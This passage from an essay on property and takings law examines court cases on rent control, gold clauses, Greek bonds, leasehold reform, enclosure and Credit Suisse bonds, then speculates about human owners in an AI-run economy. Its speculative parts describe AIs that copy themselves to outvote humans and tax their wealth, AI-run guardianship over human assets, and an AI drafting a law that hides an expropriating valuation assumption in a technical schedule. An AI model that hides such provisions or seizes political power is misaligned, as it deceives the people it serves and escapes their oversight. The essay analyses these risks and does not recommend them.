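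The court also declined to hear a challenge to Los Angeles's pandemic ban on evictions, even though lower courts disagree about such bans. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case* warns that landlords will remain uncertain. In March 2026 the court let stand a decision about a California water district that had to leave water in a river for migrating trout. The lower court had called this a regulatory rather than a physical taking, which makes compensation much less likely, according to *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the district.

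The New York landlords in Pacific Legal Foundation's *Cert petition challenges New York rent control law* have fared worse than the Shands family. They collect an average of $850 a month for each regulated flat, while rents in neighbouring buildings start at $6,100. New York courts dismissed their case because they had not applied for an exemption, although their lawyers say they could never have qualified for one. The landlords asked the Supreme Court in July 2026 to revive the case.

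In November 2026 a Manhattan judge, Brendan Lantry, upheld a freeze on rents for about one million New York apartments. *Judge upholds NYC rent freeze, marking win for Mamdani* (Brand, 2026) reports that the landlords had called the rent board's process a "sham" designed to deliver the mayor's campaign promise. That challenge failed. Lantry acknowledged that the freeze might harm the city's property industry but ruled that it "has a rational basis" (Inquisitr, *Judge upholds Mamdani rent freeze despite calling pledge reckless*, 2026). The ruling does not settle whether a much longer freeze would be a taking.

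Some lawyers think the Supreme Court has nevertheless become more favourable to owners. Wolf (2026), in *Cornerstones and Keystones*, accuses it of stealthily overruling several takings precedents by ignoring or neutralising essential language in them. So a claim that fails today might succeed in ten years, and later judges could reverse this shift just as quietly.

### Europe's fair balance

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property but lets states control its use in the general interest. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a state has struck a fair balance between the community's needs and the owner's rights, or has made the owner bear an individual and excessive burden.

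The test comes from a 1982 case about two properties in Stockholm. The city held expropriation permits for 23 years on one and 8 on the other, but never bought either. The authorities also banned building on them, for 25 and 12 years respectively. The court found that Sweden had upset the balance, which no single year of waiting would have done, and later awarded the owners a total of one million kronor.

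The European Court of Human Rights has also allowed laws that cause landlords very large losses. In 1989 it upheld an Austrian law that had cut one landlord's rent by about 80%. But in 2006 it ruled against Poland in a case brought by Maria Hutten-Czapska, whose family house in Gdynia had been occupied since the 1940s by tenants the authorities had installed. Polish landlords could charge only about 60% of what it cost to maintain their buildings. The court told Poland to change the law so that landlords could cover their costs and make some profit, and Poland settled with her in 2008.

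In the frozen-building example, rent falls to about 60% of upkeep in the thirtieth year. The owner might therefore win in Europe by then, perhaps somewhat earlier, even where an American court would still find the building worth something. But American owners who prove a taking are in principle entitled to market value, while the European court often accepts less compensation.

### Regulation that makes owners richer

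Many rules raise the value of the property they restrict. A homeowner who can't build a tower may gain more from the same limit on her neighbours than she loses. The Supreme Court made this point when it ruled against Penn Central, whose station was one of many landmarks the law preserved. Limits on new building also make existing homes scarcer. The economist William Fischel has argued that American homeowners dominate local politics and use zoning to protect the price of their houses. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit.

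Regulation can also enrich owners, which is a serious objection to any account in which it gradually ruins them. Over the past fifty years, homeowners in many rich cities have gained far more from planning rules than landlords have lost to rent control. Human owners who kept their influence over planning could gain in the same way, for example by keeping data centres out of their districts.

Owners who rely on a favourable rule lose money when officials drop it. New York limited the number of taxi licences, and by 2014 a licence cost more than $1 million. The city then let Uber's drivers work without one, and within a few years the price had fallen below $200,000. When Chicago's taxi owners sued over a similar change, a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that a licence gave them the right to run a taxi but not the right to exclude competitors. If regulators came to serve mainly AI firms,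 human owners would be exposed to the same kind of loss.

### Human owners under rules written for AIs

This section is conjecture. No government has adopted the measures below with AIs in mind, but each resembles a law that some democracy has used.

**Standards only AIs can meet.** England already bars landlords from letting most homes with an energy rating below E. Suppose a future city requires every building to have a certified manager who adjusts its power use within a second of a signal from the grid. A person can't react that fast, so human owners would have to hire an AI. If the AI charges 30 a year, the owner of the building in the first example keeps 20 of the 50 it earns, and the building is worth 400 to that owner. An AI firm that manages its own buildings for almost nothing would still value it at close to 1,000 and could buy it.

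An American court would probably uphold this rule under *Penn Central*, because it applies to everyone, serves a plausible safety purpose and leaves 40% of the value. A ban on any use of human-managed buildings looks more like *Lucas*, but the city could answer that the owner is free to sell to an AI. If AIs were making real offers, that argument would be stronger than Marathon's. The damage also depends on how many managers the city certifies. If hundreds competed, the fee might fall to almost nothing, and human owners could end up better off than they were with human managers.

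**Duties to use land productively.** Brazil's constitution lets the government expropriate unproductive rural land that fails to perform its "social function", and pay for it in bonds that mature over up to twenty years. During the Second World War, British county committees graded farmers and could take possession of badly farmed land, while the owner kept the title. If officials measured productivity against what an AI could do with the same plot, family gardens and most human farms would look idle.

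An order to let an AI operator onto the land would fail in the United States under *Cedar Point*, at least without compensation. A yearly fine for underused land would have a much better chance, because courts would probably treat it as a tax or an ordinary penalty. If the family couldn't pay, the government could auction the land, and after *Pung* it would owe them only what remained of the auction price after deducting the debt. The European court would ask whether the fines were excessive for that family, so the family would have a better argument there but could still lose.

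Rules too complex for a person to follow can take much of a property's income while leaving the owner with title. Suppose every landlord must file hourly reports under a million-page code that changes each day. An AI firm with a thousand flats can spread the cost of compliance across all of them. If compliance costs a human landlord 2,000 a year on a flat that earns 5,000, the rule takes 40% of the income. Courts rarely treat compliance costs as a taking, and would almost certainly uphold this rule if it applied to everyone and had some rational purpose.

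But human owners could have AIs too. A cheap AI adviser could file the reports in seconds, and complexity might then burden owners less than it does now. The adviser would have to be loyal, though, since a landlord who can't read the code can't easily check the advice.

**Competence tests and guardians.** Under ordinary guardianship law, a person can lose control of their property while still owning it. A court finds that the person can't manage the property and appoints a guardian, who can invest the money, sign contracts and decide how much the person may spend. The guardian must act in the ward's interest and usually has to submit accounts to the court. The ward normally pays the guardian's fees. Britney Spears was under California's version of this arrangement from 2008 to 2021. She kept performing and owned a fortune of roughly $60 million, but her father controlled her money for most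 of that time and drew $16,000 a month from it. Officials have also abused guardianship on a large scale, notably by imposing guardians on Indigenous owners.

*Guardianship* (2026), a post on the blog art with code, imagines applying this to nearly everyone. AIs would keep property because they would need it among themselves, but they would require owners to pass a test, as drivers must. Candidates would have to make a profit while placing a hundred trades in a second, and read every law book in every jurisdiction. People who failed would keep the title to their wealth, but AI-run corporations would manage it. The post, partly written with AI, comes with computer-checked proofs that this outcome is necessary, but the proofs assume that safe management requires more capacity than a human has. An appendix presents the opposing argument that once the law bars humans from decisions they can't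 understand, they can no longer correct their guardians' mistakes.

A guardian could deprive a ward of the benefit of their property without stealing any of it. An annual fee of 2% of the ward's assets would cost the ward as much as a 2% wealth tax. The guardian could also reinvest the remaining income every year and refuse the ward's requests to spend it, on the grounds that spending is imprudent.

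Takings law would offer little help to people placed under guardianship, because a court would see that they still owned their assets. They would do better to rely on due process, which in the United States generally requires notice, a hearing and evidence about the particular person. The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar principle in 2008, when it ruled against Russia for stripping a man of his legal capacity without telling him about the hearing. A statute that declared all humans incompetent would almost certainly fail under current law in both the United States and Europe.

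A licensing rule would be much harder to challenge. Governments already require licences to manage other people's investments, and a legislature could extend the requirement to people who manage their own, starting with the most complex assets. Owners without a licence would have to appoint a licensed manager, but they would keep the income after fees and could sell at any time. A court applying *Penn Central* would probably uphold the rule. If the licence required a speed test, owners who failed it because of the limits of the human brain could not recover and ask a court to restore their control, as a ward under ordinary guardianship can.

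## Changing the rules that define a claim

A licensing test would change who may control an asset. A legislature can also change the asset itself, because much modern wealth consists of legal claims. A share is a right to vote and collect dividends, and a bond is a right to scheduled payments. If the rules that define a claim change, the owner still has the claim, but it may entitle her to much less.

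Legislatures and courts have changed the rules that define a claim by cancelling a contract term, making holders swap one asset for another, fixing the price at which an owner must sell, and refusing to recognise a right that people had used for generations.

### The gold clauses

A lender who fears inflation can ask for payment in something the borrower can't print. American lenders did this for decades through gold clauses. A Liberty Bond, which the US government sold to pay for the First World War, promised payment in "United States gold coin of the present standard of value". A dollar then contained 25.8 grains of gold, nine-tenths pure, so a troy ounce of pure gold was worth $20.67.

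The government removed this protection in stages. In the spring of 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered Americans to exchange their gold coins for other currency and restricted gold exports. On 5 June Congress passed a joint resolution that declared gold clauses "against public policy" and let every debtor, under old and new contracts, pay dollar for dollar in ordinary currency. In January 1934 Roosevelt cut the gold in a dollar to 15 5/21 grains, which raised the price of an ounce to $35. The gold clause would have entitled a lender to $1.69 for each dollar owed, but the resolution limited the lender to $1.

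John Perry owned a $10,000 Liberty Bond that fell due in April 1934. He demanded $16,931.25, the Treasury offered $10,000, and he took the case to court himself. About $12 billion of the government's own gold-clause bonds were still outstanding by then, so paying every holder on Perry's terms would have cost an extra $8.3 billion.

On 18 February 1935, the Supreme Court upheld the resolution for private debts, because two parties can't use a contract to limit Congress's power over the currency. But in *Perry v. United States* (1935), which concerned the government's own debts, Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes concluded that Congress had exceeded its powers when it cancelled the clause in Perry's bond. The Constitution lets Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States", and Hughes wrote that this pledge would be "a vain promise" if a later Congress could ignore it. He also relied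 on the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids anyone to question the validity of the public debt.

Perry still got no damages. Hughes reasoned that he could recover only what he had lost. If the Treasury had paid him in gold coin, other laws that the court considered valid would have stopped him from exporting it or selling it freely at home, so it would have been worth no more to him than the same number of paper dollars. He had not shown that $10,000 bought less than before, so paying him $16,931.25 would be "an unjustified enrichment".

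The point about buying power is stronger than it looks, since American consumer prices were about a tenth lower in 1934 than in 1918. The rest of the reasoning is close to circular, because the government broke its promise with one law and then used its other laws to show that the promise had been worth nothing. Justice Harlan Stone of the U.S. Supreme Court voted with the majority but saw no benefit to Perry in learning that he had "an inviolable right to performance of the gold clause". The four dissenters thought the damages could easily be calculated from the two weights of gold.

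Stone also pointed out that Congress could withdraw the right to sue over gold clauses, which it did that August. The Treasury had profited from the change. In *Copy of Document Read by Claimant on Oral Argument*, a newspaper report that Perry read to the justices, the Treasury secretary explained how he would use a $2.8 billion profit on gold. Much of that gold had come from people who had to hand it over at $20.67 an ounce.

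There was a case for cancelling the clauses in private contracts, because prices had fallen by about a quarter since 1929 and many farmers and railways could barely pay what they already owed. A 69% increase in their debts would have bankrupted some of them, which would not have helped their lenders. German judges had faced the opposite problem in 1923, when they revived claims that inflation had destroyed.

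A human saver who lends to an AI firm and asks for repayment in kilowatt-hours would rely on a similar clause. If a legislature cancelled the clause and also barred individuals from trading electricity in bulk, a court that followed *Perry* could find that the saver had lost nothing.

### Greek bonds and Argentine pensions

In early 2012 Greece could not pay its debts and wanted private bondholders to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. Under the old contracts nobody had to agree, and anyone who refused could demand full payment while the others took the loss. International bonds often include a collective action clause, which lets a large majority of holders accept new terms on behalf of all. Bonds issued under Greek law had no such clause.

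On 23 February 2012 the Greek parliament passed a law adding a collective action clause to bonds the government had already sold. The law pooled about €177 billion of debt into a single vote on new terms. These would bind every holder if holders of at least half the debt took part and two-thirds of those voting, by value, accepted. Holders of about €152 billion accepted, 5% voted against, and on 9 March the government applied the terms to the rest.

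For every €100 of old bonds, holders received €31.50 in new Greek bonds maturing between 2023 and 2042, and €15 in short-term notes from the eurozone's rescue fund. They also got a security that would pay a little if Greece's economy grew fast. The face value of their claims fell by 53.5%. But the new Greek bonds at first traded at about a quarter of face value, so the package was worth around €23.

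More than 6,000 individual Greek holders took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them in 2016. The judges accepted that Greece had been close to complete default, which might have left the old bonds worth even less. Their market price had already collapsed. The court also thought that a clause common in other countries' bonds was a proportionate way to deal with holdouts, and that the state did not have to treat small savers better than banks.

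The European Central Bank avoided the exchange because, shortly before the vote, it had swapped its Greek bonds for new ones with the same terms but different serial numbers, which the exchange did not cover. Many investors whose bonds were under foreign law, mostly English, also avoided it. The Greek parliament couldn't rewrite those contracts, and those who refused the offer, holding about €6.4 billion of bonds, received full payment.

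Majority voting is a sensible protection if all the voters have the same interest. Suppose AIs own two-thirds of a firm's bonds and all of its shares, and the bonds are worth 100. If they vote to halve the debt, they lose 33 as bondholders but gain 50 as shareholders, while the human bondholders lose 17 and gain nothing. For this reason, careful contracts forbid a borrower and its affiliates from voting on their own bonds. A statute that adds a majority-voting clause to existing bonds might not include that restriction.

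Argentina made its citizens exchange their private pension accounts for state pensions. Since 1994 many workers had paid into individual accounts run by private companies. In late 2008, with markets falling, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed moving all of them into the state system, and Congress passed the law within about a month. Around 9.5 million people had accounts, which held between $25 billion and $30 billion in total. In return the state promised pensions at least as good as the accounts would have paid.

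Argentina's government said it was rescuing pensioners from the financial crisis. The funds had lost money that year, and their fees were high. Critics thought the government wanted the cash because it had large debt payments due in 2009. For workers close to retirement, the state's promise may well have been worth more than a shrinking account. But workers who had owned a share of a fund now had a claim that later governments could revise. The state also took over the funds' stakes in about forty Argentine companies, which gave it votes at their shareholder meetings. The courts left the transfer in place.

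People in an automated economy could find a similar exchange attractive, giving up shares that they find hard to manage in return for a guaranteed income. Whether this was a good bargain would depend on who could change the guarantee later.

### The Duke of Westminster's houses

Most flats in England and Wales, and some houses, are leasehold. The buyer pays a large sum for the right to live there for perhaps 99 years, and the landlord keeps the freehold, or permanent ownership of the land and building. When the lease runs out, the home goes back to the landlord. The lease loses value as it gets shorter, and eventually banks won't lend on it. Much of Belgravia, one of the most expensive parts of London, belongs to the Duke of Westminster's family estate, which sold homes there as leaseholds.

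The Leasehold Reform Act of 1967 gave tenants of cheaper houses on long leases the right to buy the freehold whether or not the landlord wanted to sell. The government thought that in fairness the land belonged to the landlord and the building to the tenant, who had paid to maintain it. So the price covered the land, subject to the lease, but not the house.

The main dispute then became the price formula. A tenant will usually pay more for the freehold than anyone else will, because a short lease and the freehold are worth more when one person owns both. Valuers call the extra amount marriage value. In 1969 a tribunal decided that the legal price should reflect the tenant's higher bid. Parliament reversed this the same year by changing the formula to assume that the tenant was not trying to buy.

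The duke's trustees complained to the European Court of Human Rights and lost in *James v. United Kingdom* (1986). The court held that a state may transfer property from one private person to another as part of a genuine social reform, and that such a reform may justify paying less than full market value. It said it would defer to Parliament's view of the public interest unless that view was manifestly without reasonable foundation. It also found that the law had not put an excessive burden on the landlords.

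Parliament's later reforms did not all go against landlords. When it extended the right to more valuable houses in 1974, it made tenants pay for the house as well as the land and gave landlords a share of the marriage value. It extended similar terms to flats in 1993. A 2002 law set the landlord's share at half if the lease had 80 years or less to run, and at nothing if it had longer.

The Leasehold and Freehold Reform Act of 2024 abolishes marriage value payments. It also stops landlords from charging tenants for most of the sale costs, and it limits the ground rent that counts towards the price to 0.1% of the home's freehold value. Suppose a flat would be worth £500,000 as a freehold. Its lease has 60 years left at a ground rent of £200 a year and would sell for £400,000 on its own. Valuers discount the landlord's right to get the flat back at 5% a year and the rent at 6%.

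| What the tenant pays for | Old formula | 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| The flat in 60 years' time | £26,800 | £26,800 |
| Sixty years of ground rent | £3,200 | £3,200 |
| Half of the marriage value | £35,000 | nothing |
| Total | £65,000 | £30,000 |

The landlord's compensation falls by 54%, assuming that ministers, who set the discount rates under the Act, keep them the same. The government estimated that the reforms would transfer £3.7 billion from landlords to tenants who buy the freehold or extend their lease. It had estimated £3.2 billion before officials found an error in the model.

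Edwin Coe's *Breaking News* reports that six groups of landlords challenged the Act, including the London estates of the Duke of Westminster and Earl Cadogan. They lost on every point in the High Court in *Arc Time Freehold Income Authorised Fund and others v Secretary of State* (2025). The landlords argued that Parliament had wanted to help people who live in their own flats, but that the Act also helped investors who let them out. The judges thought the Act's aim was wider, to make leasehold as a whole less unfair. Marriage value exists because the tenant's lease is getting shorter, so Parliament could reasonably decide that landlords should not profit from it. The High Court also held that the new price is still reasonably related to the market value of what the landlord gives up.

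The £30,000 is roughly what an outside investor would pay for the freehold if the tenant could never buy it. But in the real market, the tenant is the most likely buyer and would pay more.

The Court of Appeal gave the landlords permission to appeal in April 2026, according to Ashfords' *Lease extensions*. In *Court of Appeal grants permission to appeal*, Ashley Wilson, a law firm that acts in leasehold cases, guessed that the hearing would come in late 2026 or early 2027. The new price rules are not yet in force because the government wants to pass another law first. That bill, announced in the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *Beginning of the end for thousand year old leasehold system* (2026), would cap ground rents at £250 a year from 2028 and cut them to zero after 40 years. A freeholder who now collects £1,000 a year from a flat would lose three-quarters of that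 income when the cap starts and the rest after 40 years.

Aristocratic landlords attract little sympathy, and there are about five million leasehold homes in England and Wales. The landlords lost despite having access to lawmakers. They met ministers, commissioned reports from valuers and economists, and sent draft amendments to members of both houses of Parliament, but the main provisions did not change. The Act completed its last stages in a single day, the day Parliament closed for an election.

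Human landowners in an AI economy would be more like the duke than his tenants, because they would be a small group holding old claims on things that a much larger group wanted to use. The assumption about who is bidding could greatly reduce what they were paid for their land. The family in the land-tax example has a plot that is worth £10,000 a year to them but, at a 5% return, would sell for £2 million to a data-centre operator. If a law let AI firms buy such plots compulsorily, at a price that assumed no AI firm was bidding, the family would get about £200,000. An AI drafting the law could put that assumption in a technical schedule that few people would read.

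The European court might well find a 90% discount excessive, but English law already allows something milder. Since 2023 ministers have been able to let public bodies buy land for certain purposes, such as affordable housing, without paying for the chance that it will later get planning permission for a more valuable use.

### The commons

In 1750 villagers in over a third of English parishes still farmed under a system with little private property in the modern sense, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution. A farmer had strips of land scattered across several large open fields and shared rights over the common, where people grazed animals and gathered fuel. Enclosure replaced this system with separate, fenced farms.

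Enclosure at first needed everybody's agreement. NBER's *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality* explains that from around 1700, the owners of three-quarters of the land by value could petition Parliament for an act that bound the others too. Commissioners then surveyed the parish, decided whose rights were valid, and gave each recognised owner a plot in exchange for those rights. Parliament passed more than 5,200 such acts between 1604 and 1914, covering about a fifth of England.

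Because owners were counted by the value of their land, one big landowner could outvote a whole village. Appealing to Parliament did little to help the villagers. In the eighteenth century a member for an English county generally had to own land worth £600 a year, and a labourer without land had no vote in county elections.

Compensation went to people who could prove a right that the law recognised. If a labourer rented a cottage and kept a cow on the common, the right to graze usually belonged to the cottage, so its owner got the new plot. People who had used the common by habit or tolerance often got nothing. The courts had been narrowing customary rights for a long time. In *Gateward's Case* (1607), judges held that living in a village did not give people a right of common, because the inhabitants were too vague and changeable a group to own one. In *Steel v. Houghton* (1788), the court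 ruled that the poor had no general right to gather leftover grain after the harvest, which many had done all their lives.

Even people who received land had to fence it and pay a share of the enclosure costs. A square one-acre plot needs ten times as much fencing per acre as a square hundred-acre plot. Owners who struggled to borrow might have had to sell, according to a research brief from the Cato Institute (2023). The brief cites earlier work on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21% after enclosure but did not change in parishes that stayed open.

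Supporters of enclosure said it would produce more food, and they were probably right. In 1808 the agricultural writer Arthur Young compared Childersley and Hardwicke, two Cambridgeshire parishes with similar soil, separated only by a hedge. Wheat yields were 50% higher in Childersley, which was enclosed. One pair of parishes is weak evidence, and landowners may have chosen to enclose the places with most to gain. In *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) tried to correct for this by using a feature of the parliamentary process that affected which parishes enclosed but, they argue, was unrelated to how well those parishes would farm. They found significantly higher crop yields in the parishes that enclosed, including a gain of about 44% for wheat. Earlier work, notably by the economic historian Robert Allen, had found only a small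 effect on output and a larger one on who owned the land.

Heldring and colleagues also report that land ownership became more unequal. With gains of that size, the winners could have paid every cottager for the lost grazing and still profited, but the procedure required them to do so only if the cottager had a right that the commissioners accepted. In enclosure's defence, the extra food helped to feed an industrial economy in which later generations lived far better, though many of the people who lost the common did not live to see it.

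People wrongly think they own some of the customary rights they rely on today. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960, in *Flemming v. Nestor*, that American workers have no accrued property right in their future Social Security pensions, however long they have paid the tax. Congress can reduce the pensions by ordinary law. In an economy where most people depend on public payments, a large part of human wealth might consist of such claims, and AIs would not need to expropriate them because nobody would legally own them.

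### Votes, emergencies and small remedies

In each case the authorities gave a public reason that many reasonable people accepted. Roosevelt and the Greek government faced real emergencies, enclosure raised yields, and leasehold tenants do have a bad deal. Judges are poorly placed to second-guess such reasons, and mostly they did not try. Even when owners won an argument about principle, as Perry did, they got little from it.

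Some of the losers lacked the votes to protect their claims, but others were numerous. The English cottagers lacked the votes, as did the duke's trustees, who had only money and connections. Foreign banks and funds, which held many of the Greek bonds, had no vote in Greece. The gold clauses fit this pattern less well. More than 20 million people had subscribed to the Liberty Loan that Perry's bond came from, yet Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide the year after the ruling. Most holders had got back dollars that bought at least as much as the ones they had lent, so they may not have felt robbed. Argentina's account holders were also numerous, and the government had promised them a pension.

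A government can take a claim from a large group of voters if it gives them something that looks similar or if they do not notice the loss. It can take a claim from a small group more openly. If human owners became a small minority of the electorate, they would be exposed to both methods.

### Credit Suisse

Bondholders won one recent case of this kind, at least in the first court. When the Swiss bank Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the authorities arranged for its rival UBS to buy it. Credit Suisse had issued about 16.5 billion Swiss francs of Additional Tier 1 bonds, or AT1s. These bonds pay high interest because their terms let the issuer or regulator reduce their value to zero in certain emergencies, such as when the bank's capital falls too low.

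On 19 March the Swiss government added an article to a three-day-old emergency ordinance that gave the financial regulator, FINMA, power to order a write-down. FINMA used that power the same day, according to Mondaq's *The Swiss Federal Administrative Court has annulled FINMA's decision on Credit Suisse*. The bondholders got nothing. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before any bondholder does, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

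Some 3,000 investors appealed, and on 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court annulled the order in a test case, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025). According to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025), the court found that the bank still met its capital requirements at the time, so the event that the contract required had not happened. It also found that the new article could not provide a legal basis for the order, because it failed the constitutional requirements for an emergency ordinance. The court went further than the judges in the Greek case by not accepting that an emergency was enough by itself.

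But the ruling did not settle what should happen to the bonds. It was a partial decision in the first of about 360 proceedings (FINMA 2025). FINMA and UBS both appealed, and the Federal Supreme Court then suspended the ruling's effect. According to Lindemann Law, a Swiss firm, the bonds therefore stay written down and worthless until the court gives a final judgment.

Courts have since ruled for the government in related cases. In July 2026 a US appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders against Switzerland because it found that the country had acted as a regulator, not a market participant (Corriere del Ticino, *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026)). Switzerland's highest court upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026)).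 In October the same court ruled that the finance ministry had acted lawfully when it cancelled or cut the bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of managers (*Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026)). A lower court had sided with the managers.

None of these rulings settles the bond case, which depends partly on what the contracts said. The case was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). By then the holders had waited more than three and a half years. At 5% a year, the delay alone had cost them about 3 billion francs, unless a court eventually adds interest.

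They may also have trouble finding someone to pay them. Mark Lieb, whose firm invests in this kind of bond, told Insurance Journal (2025) that he expected neither UBS nor Swiss taxpayers to pay. The holders include large funds with expensive lawyers, and they are suing a rich country whose courts are independent. Human pensioners with the same claim against an AI-run bank would need a court willing to rule for them, a government willing to obey it, and enough money to last until the final appeal.

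## Majorities made up of AI voters

A government that obeys its courts can still change the laws they apply, but in a democracy it needs votes to do so. Only humans can now vote in public elections. If AIs gained that right and came to outnumber humans, they could tax land, freeze rents or rewrite a compensation formula by an ordinary majority.

### Voters who can be copied

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AIs whose interests matter morally at least as much as a person's. Political equality would seem to require letting them vote. But anyone with enough hardware can copy a program exactly and almost at once, while a human group needs a generation to increase its number of voters. The paper concludes that digital minds could become an enormous supermajority and gain control over public payments and the system of property rights.

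If one million AIs got the vote and the number of AI voters doubled every six months, there would be more than 8 billion of them after six and a half years, roughly as many as there are people. They could become a majority in a single country sooner. About 245 million Americans were eligible to vote in 2024. If one million AIs joined them at one presidential election, the AIs would be 0.4% of the electorate. By the next election, eight doublings later, there would be 256 million AI voters, a narrow majority.

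Hardware would limit this growth, but votes might still be cheap. If a copy only has to exist on polling day and costs $10 to run that day, 245 million votes would cost about $2.5 billion. Candidates, parties and other groups spent roughly $15 billion on the 2024 American federal elections.

Shulman and Bostrom also expect owners to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. If every copy could vote, a developer that replaced one model with its successor would replace millions of voters at once. Whoever decided which minds to run would then control the electorate, and might well be human. A billionaire with a large data centre could outvote other humans long before AIs had political goals of their own.

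AI voters would not necessarily vote as a bloc. Shulman and Bostrom point out that some digital minds could differ from one another more than a person differs from a cat. AIs built by rival firms might also disagree about most things. Exact copies of one mind would be more likely to vote together, since they start with the same opinions.

The same arithmetic affects a basic income. Suppose a government pays 10,000 a year to each of 8 billion people, which costs 80 trillion a year. It then extends the payment to digital minds, which start at one million and double every six months. After ten years there are about a trillion of them, and an equal share of the same budget is 76 a year, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but would leave a person to starve.

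Paying according to need would not help either. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. Each month of human life would then take as much energy as 120 months of digital life, so a government that wanted to sustain as much life as possible would give humans nothing.

The copies would also work, and their output might pay for a larger budget. But the budget would have to grow about 130-fold in those ten years to keep the payment at 10,000. Shulman and Bostrom expect competition between copies to push their wages down towards the cost of running them, which would leave little of those wages to tax. The surplus would go to whoever owned the land, energy and hardware, and a majority of poor AI voters would have an obvious reason to tax those owners.

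### Limiting the votes of copies

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Either can be done in several ways, all of which have weaknesses.

One way to keep minds from gaining influence by copying themselves would be to give each lineage, meaning a mind and everything copied from it, a single vote. In a lineage of a million, each member would have a millionth of a vote. Shulman and Bostrom defend such rules by asking what we would do if people could duplicate themselves. They expect that we would change the constitution to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most clones.

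Giving each lineage of AI copies a single vote would require a legal definition of a lineage, and firms would build minds that differed just enough to count as separate lineages. A firm could train a thousand models separately, or alter each copy slightly and register it as new. The rule would also become less fair over time. Two copies that have spent ten years in different jobs may have as little in common as two siblings, and a billion such minds could reasonably object to sharing one vote.

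Making new copies wait 18 years to vote, as children do, would only postpone the problem. In the example of one million AIs, AI voters would outnumber humanity after 24.5 years instead of 6.5.

Governments could instead limit copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest quotas, or a bond that covers the needs of each new mind. The bond would protect the welfare budget, but anyone rich enough to post it many times could still use copies to sway elections. A quota would have to apply to every computer able to run a mind, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that this means monitoring privately owned machines. If AIs do nearly all the work, a country that limits their number also limits its own output, while its rivals may set no such limit.

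Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting the political power of illegal AI copies so that nobody has a reason to make them, though this would penalize minds that had no say in how they came to exist.

A separate human chamber with a veto looks like a stronger safeguard, because AIs couldn't override it by outnumbering humans. Britain's House of Lords was similar, with mostly hereditary members who included many of the country's great landowners. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that contained new taxes on land. The government stayed in power through two elections and got the king to promise to create enough new lords to outvote the existing ones. To avoid this, the Lords gave up their veto over taxation in August 1911. A human chamber would need membership rules that the other chamber couldn't change. Even then, it could block only new laws, so it couldn't stop inflation from lowering the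 real threshold of an existing tax.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold human rights and privileges, and that will design their successors to want the same. They are uneasy about engineering voters to consent, and compare it to shaping children's preferences by editing genes. Developers also can't yet give an AI exactly the values they intend, and a small error could grow over many generations of successors. A developer with that skill could use it to protect its own property instead.

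The simplest remedy is to give AIs no votes. Only humans could then change that rule, so it is more secure than a quota that AI voters could help to repeal. Human parties might still change it. In 1867 the British Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli pushed through a large extension of the franchise partly to outmanoeuvre his Liberal opponents. A party that expected to win most of the AI vote would be similarly tempted to enfranchise AIs.

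### Ten voters and a tax

An AI majority could take human property, but it might not want to. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard, 1981) gives the standard economic model of what majorities want. In the model, a government taxes everyone at one flat rate and divides the proceeds equally, so anyone with a below-average income gains. Under majority rule, the voter with the median income decides the rate. If a few rich people pull the average income above the median, the median voter wants a tax.

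Meltzer and Richard wrote about income, but the same logic applies to wealth. With nine AI voters and one human voter, average wealth is 15 if each AI owns 10 and the human owns 60. The average is 19 if each AI owns 20 and the human owns 10.

| Measure | Each AI | The human |
|---|---|---|
| First case: 20% flat tax, shared equally | +1 | −9 |
| Second case: 20% flat tax, shared equally | −0.2 | +1.8 |
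| Second case: everything the human owns, shared among the AIs | +1.1 | −10 |

The AIs vote for the flat tax when the human is rich and against it when the human is poor, because it would then transfer money from them to the human. Even in that case, they would gain from a tax on the human alone, an option that Meltzer and Richard's model excludes by assuming one rate for everybody. Actual tax codes contain many exemptions, and one for "productive capital" would let the AIs tax only humans without naming them in the law.

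In the model, the median voter doesn't want to take everything, because high taxes discourage people from producing. Suppose that in the first case every ten percentage points of tax shrink everyone's wealth by 4%. The AIs do best with a tax rate of 25%. Each AI ends up with 10.125 instead of 10, and the human with just under 44 instead of 60. The nine AIs together gain about 1.1, and the human loses about 16.

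The human would therefore do better to pay each AI 0.5 to drop the tax, which would cost 4.5 in total and leave the AIs better off too. A rich minority could plausibly survive by making deals like this, but it would have to make a new one before every election and would get a little poorer each time.

In the second case, AIs could gain more by also taking from other AIs than by taking only from the human. Six of the AIs could outvote the other three and the human, take all 70 that those four own, and gain 11.7 each, ten times what they would get from the human alone. Such a coalition is fragile, because the three losing AIs can offer three of the winners a better deal and form a new majority. An alliance of all nine against the human is easier to hold together, since no member has to fear being outvoted next time.

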